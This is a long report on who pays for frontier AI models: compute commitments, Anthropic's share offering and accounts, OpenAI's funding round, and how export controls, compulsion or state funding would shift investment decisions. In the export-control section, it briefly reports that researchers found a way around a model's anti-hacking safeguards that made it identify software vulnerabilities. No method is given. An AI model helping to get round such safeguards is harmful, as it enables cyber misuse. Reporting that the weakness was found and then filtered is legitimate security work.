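# Who Would Pay for the Next Frontier AI Models if Government Stepped In

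## How frontier models are paid for and why investors pay

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. Only a few companies train such models, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Their largest expense is compute, the computing power they use to train and run models. Shareholders, lenders and large technology companies put up most of the money and expect to profit from it.

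Governments could take over part of that role by spending directly, guaranteeing loans, buying shares, placing military orders or taxing the people who use AI. Private investors now judge whether the next model is worth its price, and each of these measures would affect that judgment. To see what a government would change, one has to know how investors reach that judgment and how much money depends on it.

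### What the money buys

Training a model means adjusting a vast set of internal numbers until the model predicts its training material well and can then carry out tasks. A full training run occupies a data center's worth of specialized chips for weeks or months. Before the run, researchers test designs and mixtures of data in many smaller experiments, most of which never reach a customer. Afterwards they test the model and correct it. The staff who do this work are highly paid, but chips and electricity cost more.

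The same chips can train a model one week and serve paying users the next, so computing capacity bought for research keeps some of its value if the research disappoints, as long as there are customers to serve. At present, most of the spending goes to research. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving existing customers.

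Developers rent much of their computing capacity from cloud companies. A compute commitment is a contract in which a developer promises to pay for capacity over several years. Developers can also rent at short notice, but this is expensive. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term arrangements in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. Long contracts are therefore a cheaper way to grow, but they oblige the developer to keep paying even if customers leave.

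### Where the money comes from

Anthropic's revenue covered nearly all of its operating expenses, including research, in the third quarter of 2026. The company took in $17.0 billion and had operating expenses of $17.5 billion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Investors' money mainly funds expansion, because AI companies have to pay for next year's data centers before they receive next year's revenue.

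Share sales are the main source of that money. Until late 2026, the leading independent developers sold shares privately to investment funds and other companies. OpenAI raised $122 billion this way in March from Amazon, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the chipmaker Nvidia and others (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round*). Those investors valued the whole company at $852 billion. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion.

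Google can pay for Gemini out of its advertising and cloud profits, so it doesn't need outside investors to approve each model. Its managers still have to weigh a training run against other uses of the cash, and its shareholders can sell if they disagree with the decision. But these checks on spending are looser and slower than those on a company that has to keep raising money from investors.

Developers rely less on debt than the companies that build their data centers do. Developers have credit lines and have issued convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Banks often lend to data center builders because a developer has promised to rent the building for many years. Such a compute commitment supports borrowing that does not appear among the developer's own loans.

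Supplier financing is the least familiar source of funding. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper, made up of $42.2 billion in convertible notes and $32 billion in nonvoting shares. Amazon had since invested $5 billion more and promised up to another $20 billion. Anthropic had committed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services within a decade. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors), Amazon's quarterly report also records a credit facility that becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers compute.

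Critics call such arrangements circular, and they are, in that some of the cash the supplier invests comes back as a customer's payment. The supplier still has a sound reason to agree. If it invests $5 billion, the developer spends it all on the supplier's compute, and the supplier keeps 30 cents of each dollar as profit, the supplier earns back $1.5 billion and its stake costs it a net $3.5 billion. It can therefore accept terms that a pension fund would refuse. In exchange, it takes on a concentrated risk, because if the developer fails, the supplier loses both an investment and a very large customer.

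### Anthropic's share offering and accounts

In November 2026 Anthropic became the first of the independent developers to hold an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on November 17, proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later Anthropic (2026) raised the offering to 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. The banks that ran the sale then used their option to buy 147 million more. The sale brought in $93.5 billion in total, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders who sold, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026).

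A private sale alongside the offering brought in another $26.0 billion at the same price. Radar Digital's *Anthropic surpasses SpaceX with record IPO of US$ 81.3 billion* (2026) named Google, Nvidia and five other technology companies as the expected participants, so supplier finance accounted for more than a fifth of the $117.6 billion Anthropic received before fees. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

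The investors who bought these shares got very little say over what Anthropic builds. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. The founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect the majority of the board. The technology companies in the private sale received non-voting shares. Investors' power over Anthropic lies in the price they will pay for its shares the next time it raises money, and after raising $117.6 billion it may not need to do so for a while.

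Anthropic's quarterly revenue had been only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and had reached $11.6 billion by the second quarter of 2026. It grew again in the third quarter, but the operating result fell from a profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to the expensive short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

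Most of the $23.3 billion net loss for the quarter came from the convertible notes and took no money out of the company. Holders can exchange the notes for shares, so the notes become more valuable as the company does, and accounting rules treat that increase in what the company owes as a loss.

The compute commitments, by contrast, require cash. When the prospectus first came out in late October, readers put the total at roughly $800 billion. A week later, Rijo found $895.4 billion in the amended version, including $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments outside that total.

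How heavy this burden is depends on when the payments are due. AdValorem's investor note *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) puts $69.8 billion in the twelve months from the end of September 2026 and nearly half of the total before the end of 2030, an average of a little over $100 billion a year. About $213.8 billion is in contracts that Anthropic may be able to end or that depend on conditions still unresolved. Third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $67.8 billion, so Anthropic owes its suppliers slightly more over the coming year than it would collect from customers if sales stopped growing. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The proceeds of the two share sales bring that to about $264 billion, enough for well over two years of payments at the average rate through 2030 if the company had no revenue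 and no other costs.

### OpenAI's funding round

OpenAI tried to raise money in the same months and had a harder time. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called September an "ill-advised moment to go public", and the company sought one more private round to fund it in the meantime. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors offered to buy in at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion. By the end of September, the plan was to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. In October, the valuation under discussion had dropped to $1.25 trillion, with investors from the United Arab Emirates leading the proposed round.

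*OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that investors transferred $11 billion on November 6 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and that OpenAI hoped for up to $9 billion more. The rest had not arrived by the start of December. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) confirms the lower target of $20 billion and a public offering in the first half of 2027. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had extended the deadline for investors to commit. One financial adviser told the newspaper that no wealthy client had shown interest.

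Compute commitments do not explain the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, because each company's commitments are about thirteen times its yearly revenue. The Information put OpenAI's commitments at more than $665 billion in July, and the company ended the third quarter with revenue at a yearly rate of $50 billion. The comparison is rough, since the two companies may count revenue differently and the figure for OpenAI's commitments is older. Their growth differs far more. OpenAI's revenue had risen 77% in a year and Anthropic's more than 1,100%. Losses matter too. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) puts OpenAI's operating losses at nearly 24 times Anthropic's, although Anthropic is so close to break-even that almost any rival would look bad by this measure.

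Private money was still available, and a valuation of $1.25 trillion is nearly 50% above OpenAI's valuation in March. But by holding out for that valuation instead of $1.4 trillion, investors demanded a higher return. If they expect OpenAI to be worth $2 trillion in three years, they would earn about 13% a year by buying in at $1.4 trillion and about 17% by buying in at $1.25 trillion. A developer that must pay a higher return can afford fewer models.

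### The investment rule

A company's cost of capital is the average yearly return that its shareholders and lenders demand, weighted by how much money each group provides. A company that gets four fifths of its funds from shareholders who want 17% and one fifth from lenders who want 7% has a cost of capital of 15%. Shareholders want more because they are paid last if the company fails. More uncertain businesses have a higher cost of capital.

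The cost of capital makes sums of money at different dates comparable. At 15%, a dollar that arrives in a year is worth 1/1.15 dollars today, or about 87 cents, because 87 cents invested at 15% would have grown into a dollar. A dollar in two years is worth 1/1.15², about 76 cents. Net present value is the sum of all expected future profits, each reduced in this way, minus the sum invested. For a model that costs I and earns gross profits of P₁ and P₂ in its two years on the market, with a cost of capital r:

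NPV = P₁/(1 + r) + P₂/(1 + r)² − I

A model's net present value depends on its gross profit, which is revenue minus the cost of serving customers. If the net present value is positive, the model earns more than its investors could expect elsewhere at similar risk. A developer that skips a generation of frontier models may also lose customers, researchers and experience that it would need for the next one. So investors should fund a frontier model if its net present value, plus the value of remaining able to compete, is greater than zero.

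A hypothetical model costs $20 billion and earns a profit of $15 billion in its first year, $9 billion in its second, and nothing after that. Total profits exceed the cost by $4 billion if timing is ignored. The table shows, in billions of dollars, what happens to that surplus. For simplicity, the developer pays the whole cost at the start and collects each year's profit at year-end.

| Case | Cost of capital | Year one | Year two | Value today | After the $20 billion cost |
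|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 15% | 15 | 9 | 19.85 | −0.15 |
| Cheaper capital | 8% | 15 | 9 | 21.60 | +1.60 |
| Extra assured profit | 15% | 16 | 10 | 21.47 | +1.47 |
| Strong rival in year two | 15% | 15 | 6 | 17.58 | −2.42 |
| Strong rival, cheaper capital | 8% | 15 | 6 | 19.03 | −0.97 |

In the starting case, with a 15% cost of capital, the model narrowly fails to break even. It would break even at about 14.4%. If the developer could raise money at 8%, closer to what an electricity utility pays, the model would gain about $1.6 billion. With the cost of capital still at 15%, an extra $1 billion of assured profit in each of two years, from a customer who has promised to buy, would help nearly as much. It would arguably help more, because a reliable buyer's promise is safer than ordinary sales and should be discounted at a lower rate. At 5%, the two payments would be worth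 $1.86 billion today, and the model would gain about $1.7 billion.

Most forms of government support would act on these two factors, making capital cheaper or income more certain. Neither eliminates risk. If a guarantor lowers the developer's cost of capital by promising to cover losses, the guarantor pays if the model fails.

Lower interest rates also help models less than the infrastructure around them. Cutting the discount rate from 15% to 8% raises the present value of the two-year model's profits by 9%. The same cut raises the value of an asset with level income over twenty years, such as a power plant, by 57%, because far more of its income comes in later years, which a high rate discounts heavily. A policy that works through interest rates will therefore do much more for power supply and buildings than for training runs.

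### Why a model loses value quickly

The example assumes that the model earns money for two years, and much less in the second, because of how customers buy. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and Kahn notes that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Companies that have built their software around one model can often switch to another with modest effort. When a better model appears, the developer of the old one has to cut its price or lose users.

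In the third quarter of 2026, revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI moved as one would expect if customers follow quality from one release to the next. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) links Anthropic's slower growth to a period when users disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said his company's recovery began with the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Accounts of two companies over a few months are thin evidence, and Mowshowitz also mentions a possible seasonal dip.

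Developers also undercut their own older models by charging less for new ones. Anthropic estimated that lower prices on new model versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because usage grew much faster than prices fell. But that growth came from the newer models, so it did not extend the earning life of older ones whose training the company had already paid for.

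In the table, a strong rival that takes $3 billion out of the second year's profit costs the developer about $2.3 billion in today's money, which is more than the developer would gain if its cost of capital fell from 15% to 8%. The length of a model's lead therefore matters more to its funders than the cost of capital.

Some of what the developer paid for outlasts the model. Data centers can train the next model, engineers keep what they learned from the last one, and revenue from customers who stay helps fund the next one. The rule needs its additional term to account for this lasting value.

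### Why rivals may rationally overspend

A frontier model can be worth building at a loss if it raises the developer's chance of holding a leading position later. The value of that higher chance is the increase in probability multiplied by the value of the position. If building the model raises the chance by five percentage points and the position is worth $100 billion, the developer could lose up to $5 billion on the model itself and still be right to build it.

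At the valuations of late 2026, the term easily outweighs the rest of the sum. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offering price, and the starting case in the table loses $0.15 billion, one ten-thousandth of that value. An investor who thinks that skipping the model would add even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing the whole company should therefore be willing to fund the model. The weakness of this argument is that nobody can measure a chance that small, so a developer that wants to spend can always claim there is one.

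Some developers believe that winning the AI race would be worth more than market valuations suggest. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as resting on a plan of "closing the loop", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and as warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If the race works that way, a small lead could grow by itself, and a developer that skipped one generation of models might never return to the frontier.

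Competition then puts developers in what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, where each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had held back. In a simple example, two developers have equally good models, and each will earn $15 billion if neither trains a successor. A successor costs $20 billion. If only one developer builds one, it earns $40 billion, or $20 billion after costs, and its rival earns $3 billion. If both build, they share the market and each earns $25 billion, or $5 billion after costs. Building is the better choice for each developer whether its rival holds back ($20 billion instead of $15 billion) or builds ($5 billion instead of $3 billion). So both build, and each ends up with $5 billion instead of the $15 billion it would have earned if neither had built.

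The two companies are overspending only from their shareholders' point of view. Customers get better models sooner and at lower prices, and much of the missing $20 billion may well have gone to them. Whether society loses depends on what else the money could have been used for and on the dangers of moving fast. An agreement to hold back would need every serious competitor to join. Anthropic, in Mowshowitz's reading, will slow down only if the whole industry does. Agreements among competitors to limit output also tend to break competition law.

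The largest investors with shares in several developers have a reason not to push for restraint, because they also sell the chips and cloud services that developers use to compete. Nvidia bought into OpenAI's March round and was among the expected buyers in Anthropic's private sale. Amazon holds stakes in both companies. As shareholders, they would gain if the developers competed less, since they bear the losses on both sides, but as suppliers they get paid whichever developer wins.

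### Two readings of the same accounts

Skeptics begin with the gap between what Anthropic has committed to spend and what its customers have committed to buy. Its compute contracts run for years, and it must pay much of the money whether or not it uses the capacity. By June 2026, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, according to Kahn. If revenue fell by a fifth from its third-quarter level, the company would lose $3.4 billion a quarter and could cut little of the cost. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that it must increase revenue rapidly to meet its commitments and that it expects growth to slow.

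Optimists read the same document as showing a company that has spent little of its investors' money. Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised up to the autumn, $131 billion still in hand, and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. The enormous losses in the headlines came from revaluing the notes. Optimists see the commitments as a sensible response by a company that was short of compute and was paying extra to get it by the month.

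The disagreement is largely about research spending. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, after spending $9.7 billion on compute for research and future models. Without that spending, it would have had a profit of about $9 billion. Optimists see the spending as an investment, like building a factory, by a business that is otherwise very profitable. Skeptics reply that a factory lasts for decades and a model for perhaps two years, so the company has to spend the $9.7 billion again, and more, just to keep its customers. The skeptics have the stronger argument as long as models go out of date this fast. The optimists' case improves if revenue grows faster than the cost of each new generation of models. That happened in the first half of 2026 but not in the third quarter, when the adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and the donation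 charges, fell from 19% to 15%.

PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, estimated that the $965 billion valuation investors accepted in May would require gross margins of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. With a margin below 35%, the fair value would fall by 70% to 81%. PitchBook estimated the margin at about 44% in the second quarter. The prospectus later pointed to a much higher margin, since the $2.4 billion cost of serving customers was only about 15% of first-half revenue. That figure depends on how the company divides the cost of chips used for both customers and research.

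The revenue condition is harder to judge, and the $1.5 trillion offering price made it stricter. Anthropic's revenue was running at $67.8 billion a year in the third quarter, and it would have to grow roughly 50% to 60% every year until 2030 to reach even the range PitchBook gave for the lower valuation. Revenue grew 47% in the three months to September alone, down from 144% in the three months before.

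## What would count as government overriding the market

Investors in frontier AI supply money, choose which developers get it, bear the gains and losses, and stop funding developers that fail. They were choosing among developers in the autumn of 2026, when they funded Anthropic readily but held out for a lower valuation at OpenAI. Stopping funding is the hardest of these functions to observe, because a developer that loses its investors' confidence will often find a buyer or shrink before the money runs out.

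Government overrides the market when the state, rather than investors, decides whether anyone builds the next frontier model and who builds it. Of the four functions that test for this, choosing recipients and ending funding matter more than supplying money and bearing losses, because only the first two are decisions. A state can make those decisions while others supply the money and bear the losses, and it can also fund the work and bear the losses without making the decisions.

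A government can therefore override the market to different degrees. It has more influence over the frontier if it supports five developers instead of picking one of them, and if it can order a model as well as forbid one. The table shows who performs each function under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Supplies money | Chooses who builds | Bears gains and losses | Ends funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
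| Privately funded developer | Investors | Investors | Investors | Investors |
| State fund investing on commercial terms | Investors and state | Investors and state, for profit | Investors and state | Investors and state, for profit |
| State pays every bill, company decides | State | Company | State | State, or nobody |
| Government laboratory | State | State | State | State |

A state fund that buys shares at the price private investors pay, and sells when they would sell, does not override the market. Its money is public, but it calculates net present value the same way they do. European Union regulators similarly distinguish an investment from a subsidy by asking whether a private investor in the same position would have put in the money on the same terms.

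It is less clear whether government is overriding the market when private investors hesitate. In November 2026, they valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, below the $1.4 trillion it had wanted. If a state fund had paid $20 billion at the higher valuation, its shares would have been worth about $17.9 billion at the private investors' price, and the other $2.1 billion would have been a subsidy.

The third arrangement in the table is a thought experiment in which the state pays all of a developer's bills and takes any profit, but the company's managers choose what to build. If officials renew the budget every year, managers will propose models they expect officials to approve, and the state has the final decision even if it never refuses. If the state has promised to pay forever, investors no longer decide what gets built, but neither does the state, so this isn't override. Taxpayers might well prefer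 override in that case, since nobody would be weighing the cost of the next model against other uses of the money.

### Funding, owning, controlling and buying

People often use "nationalization" loosely for any close tie between a state and a developer. A state that funds a developer gives it money, perhaps as a research grant, and may get neither shares nor a product in return. A state that owns part of a developer holds shares and has a claim on its profits. A state that controls a developer decides what it may build or sell, and to whom. A state that buys from a developer pays to use its models, like any other customer.

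Private investors already own parts of AI companies without controlling them. Amazon's shares in Anthropic, for example, carry no votes. A government that bought a large stake on the same terms would not control the company either. A customer's influence depends on how much revenue the developer would lose without it. An agency that accounts for half of a developer's sales can shape the next model, while one that accounts for 1% can ask for small changes.

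The state's relation to the developer also determines what it loses if a model fails. As a funder it loses the grant, and as an owner it loses the value of its shares. As a customer it can buy from another company. A state that only controls the developer loses no money, because investors paid for the model.

### Soft nationalization

AI governance researchers Cheng and Katzke (2024) expected the US government to prefer controlling AI developers to owning them. They used the term "soft nationalization" for a process in which the government gains more and more say over developers through separate measures, without taking the companies over. They argued that the government will want this influence because private American companies lead in AI, their models will matter for war and espionage, and the government cares a great deal about staying ahead of China. Its many options range from mild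 measures, such as reporting requirements and permanent government liaisons inside the company, to stronger ones, such as approval of customers or large training runs, and seats on the board.

Cheng and Katzke thought government ownership was less likely, partly because officials would fear damaging the competition that had put American companies ahead. A takeover would also be expensive and meet fierce legal and political resistance. Companies such as Google have tied their AI work closely to the rest of their business, so a government could not easily take over the AI work alone. Officials could also probably meet their national security goals without owning anything.

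The expense of a takeover may be less of an obstacle than it seems. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) points out that the US Constitution lets the government seize almost any private property, including shares, if it pays "just compensation". In his simplest example, the government takes over a company with 100 million shares priced at $2 each by paying shareholders $200 million. Anthropic's first-day value of $1.75 trillion is about a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year, and Porcaro argues that the government might pay far less than the market value. The government could also try to take only the founders' special share and the trust's power to elect directors. Investors would then keep their shares in a government-controlled company.

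Critics also object that Cheng and Katzke treat AI as an ordinary technology. If political leaders believed that a developer was close to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, they might override legal and economic obstacles. Cheng and Katzke reply that owning the developer would still give the government little extra control, and that government involvement would probably grow over two to five years, starting with milder measures. This is persuasive if concern rises gradually, but a sudden scare would leave less time for milder measures.

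One weakness of the concept is that it covers both a duty to report a training run and a government veto over it, although only the veto affects the decision to build. It also doesn't specify who pays. A government that controls developers without owning or funding them still needs money from investors, who can refuse.

### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it before other customers' orders. In 2020 President Trump used it to make General Motors prioritize ventilators for Covid-19 patients, and the government agreed to pay about $489 million for 30,000 ventilators. President Biden used the act in a 2023 executive order to make AI developers report their largest training runs. Trump revoked that executive order in 2025.

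A priority order would redirect an AI developer's output but leave its funding mostly unchanged. The regulations let a company charge its usual price, so the government would be a paying customer that the developer could not turn away. Other customers would have to wait when compute was scarce, and some would move to a rival. But investors would still decide whether to fund the next model, and would still lose their money if it failed. The regulations also let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, so a developer could use that rule in court to contest an order to train a new kind of model.

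The act also lets the president allocate materials and facilities. If the government used this power to send scarce chips to one developer instead of another, it would override the market at almost no public expense, because it would be choosing who builds the next frontier model while investors paid for the chips.

### The export controls of June 2026

The US government has already intervened heavily in the AI market without paying. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general sale and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive work. Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities, and the government learned of the report. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic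 that it needed a license to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model.

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but dozens of security executives made a similar point in an open letter, calling the capability normal for any model that writes secure code.

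The legal basis was new. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that officials had issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 under which remote use of software was not an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog says it is unsettled whether a developer "exports" anything when its model answers a foreign user. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that a senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the controls beforehand and that the law did not require them to.

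Developers had reason to expect something milder, because on June 2 President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary system of early government access to new models. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, stresses that nothing in the order authorizes mandatory licensing. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department demanded a license under older export law. The two actions did not formally conflict, but a company that had relied on the order would have misjudged its risk.

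On June 26 the department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which said Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and both models were back the next day, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and a "significant compute allocation" for government research. So the government paid nothing and stood to receive compute that investors had funded. Some of these promises continued earlier cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic conceded because of the controls.

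Officials had decided who could use a model that investors had already paid for. They had not decided who would build the next one, so they controlled access without overriding the market. This would come closer to an override if developers expected to need permission for every release, and there are signs of this. On June 26 another developer released new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced systems. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back* describes the result as a "de-facto licensing regime". A developer that needs approval to sell a model has good reason to consult officials before spending billions on training it.

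The episode fits Cheng and Katzke's prediction that the government would restrict developers' customers before it tried to own the companies. It fits less well with their expectation that the government would avoid holding back American research, because the order also cut off Anthropic's foreign staff.

### Power, permits and chips

Governments regulate much of what the data centers for frontier models need. Woodward and Rogoyski date US controls on advanced chip exports to China to October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a broader rule that would have capped the computing power most countries could import, but the Trump administration withdrew it before its main obligations took effect. Such a rule affects where companies can build but requires no public spending. Regulators also influence how soon a utility can connect a new site and what it may charge, and local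 authorities grant building permits.

Delay alone can make a project unprofitable. The hypothetical $20 billion model in the starting case earns profits worth $19.85 billion today. If the developer has already spent the money but waits an extra year for the power connection it needs to serve customers, those profits are worth only $17.26 billion, even if no rival catches up in the meantime. The loss grows from $0.15 billion to $2.74 billion. A government that can speed up the connection by a year is therefore offering something worth about $2.6 billion, and the developer might accept burdensome conditions in return, such as giving officials early access to its models.

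No single government holds all these powers in the United States. The federal government controls chip exports, while states and local authorities decide most questions about land and many about electricity, so a county can block a data center that the president wants. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a US survey in which opposition to local data centers rose 12 percentage points in four months.

Permits and licenses work better for stopping projects than for starting them. Officials can use them to choose among the models that investors are willing to fund. To get a model that investors won't fund, the state has to pay for it, improve its expected profits or use compulsion.

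### What the risk of intervention costs investors

Investors hardly reacted to the June controls. Anthropic was not yet publicly traded, but traders could bet on the value of its shares through a contract on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. The contract fell about 3.7% to $1,627, according to Miami Herald's *Anthropic ban forces investor rethink of political risk*, while the wider market showed no clear effect. Oninvest's *The Anthropic case* reports that the contract soon recovered to about $1,711, above its price before the fall. Shares in the Chinese developer Zhipu rose 33%, though Zhipu had also just presented a new model.

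A 3.7% fall would have been about $36 billion on Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion. The whole company took in only about $2.4 billion in an average 19 days of that quarter. If the fall meant anything, traders feared not only the lost sales but also that the government would do it again. But the evidence is weak, because few people traded the contract and the fall did not last.

The forecasting company FutureSearch found that the ban mainly lowered its pessimistic forecast for Anthropic's valuation 90 days ahead, which was about $627 billion during the ban. Its median forecast held near $1.1 trillion. After the government lifted the controls, the pessimistic forecast recovered toward $720 billion, reversing half to three quarters of the drop.

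A small chance of permanent withdrawal can still change an investment decision. Suppose the state has a probability p each year of taking a model off the market for good, after which it earns nothing. Investors who would otherwise want a return of r then need the project to offer a higher return, r*, in the case where nothing goes wrong:

1 + r* = (1 + r)/(1 − p)

With r at 15% and p at 5%, r* is about 21%, which lowers the value of the model's profits in the starting case from $19.85 billion to $18.53 billion. This $1.3 billion loss would cancel three quarters of the gain from cutting the cost of capital from 15% to 8%. Shorter interruptions do less damage. A 19-day shutdown every year would cost about 5% of each year's profit, or $1.0 billion in present value, if customers neither postponed their purchases nor left for good. Anthropic's compute commitments make any interruption more dangerous.

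The formula describes only lower expected profits. Whether investors also raise r depends on whom the state targets. When it restricts one developer, rivals may gain, and an investor with shares in several developers loses less. If it restricts all of them, investors can't protect themselves by spreading their money across the industry, so they will want a higher return for holding any of it. Restrictions on a single company can also raise r if investors take them as a sign that the others will be restricted too.

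Developers may also change their plans. In Roytburg (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, the cloud analyst David Linthicum warned of a "chilling effect". Roytburg suggests that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model, but OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra on the market by the autumn.

Anthropic warned buyers of its shares in its prospectus that similar restrictions could return, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists possible nationalization and the company's dispute with the Pentagon among the political risks. Investors still valued the company more than 50% higher in November than in May, though they might have paid more without the political risk.

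Governments can reduce this risk without giving up control. In June, Anthropic accepted that the state should be able to block unsafe models, but asked for a process set out in law and based on technical facts. A strict rule that developers know in advance may cost investors less than a lenient one that officials can change suddenly, because a developer can design its model to meet a known rule before it spends the $20 billion. If officials want to keep the power to change rules suddenly and still have investors fund frontier models, they have to leave enough profit to make up for the added risk.

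## The argument that the state will have to pay

If investors refuse to fund a new model, governments can't get it built with export controls and permits, and some people expect governments to face that problem soon. In *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?*, written for the research organization RAND, Parker, Miller and Levaunt (2025) describe a range of plausible futures, focusing on who pays to train the models. They start from the exponential growth in the chips and electricity that new models need, and ask who would pay if that growth continued.

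According to Parker and colleagues, some people think governments should coordinate national and even global resources to fund very large investments in AI, because it could transform productivity and well-being and give great advantages to whoever develops it first. Others think private companies may well be able to raise the money themselves. The paper offers a framework for judging when public or private funding is appropriate.

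The argument that the state will have to pay has four premises:

1. The next models will cost more than private investors will supply.
2. Their value to a nation's security exceeds what any company can earn from them.
3. The state can raise the money.
4. The state would rather pay than regulate developers, compel them or simply buy the finished product.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each has a 70% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is only 24%. They are probably not independent, though, since a war scare could make several true at once.

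### Whether private money will run out

Training costs have grown fast enough to make a shortage of private money look inevitable. Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, said that the cost of training was roughly tripling each year (Fortune, 2024). World Commerce Review's *The tension between AI and productivity* uses a lower rate, about 2.5 times a year, and projects that a single model would cost $60 billion in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035, though it calls the second figure implausible. The choice of rate matters a great deal, since a cost of $100 million in 2023 would reach $61 billion in 2030 if it grew 2.5 times a year and $219 billion if it tripled each year.

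Such estimates usually count only the part of the chips' working life that a training run uses, but somebody has to pay for the whole data center before the run begins. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Who Owns the Foundation?* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the full Ohio campus where OpenAI wants to lease a data center could cost close to $500 billion. If everything on the campus lasted four years and a training run took 100 days, the run would use about 7% of the campus's value, or $34 billion. At that rate, a $60 billion run would need a campus worth nearly $880 billion. Investors will finance that only if they expect revenue from other work to cover the cost of the remaining 93% of its life.

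Markets were already supplying money on this scale in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together made more than $210 billion in capital expenditures in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast that nine American and Chinese cloud companies would spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. An $880 billion campus built over three years would cost about a fifth of that 2027 forecast each year.

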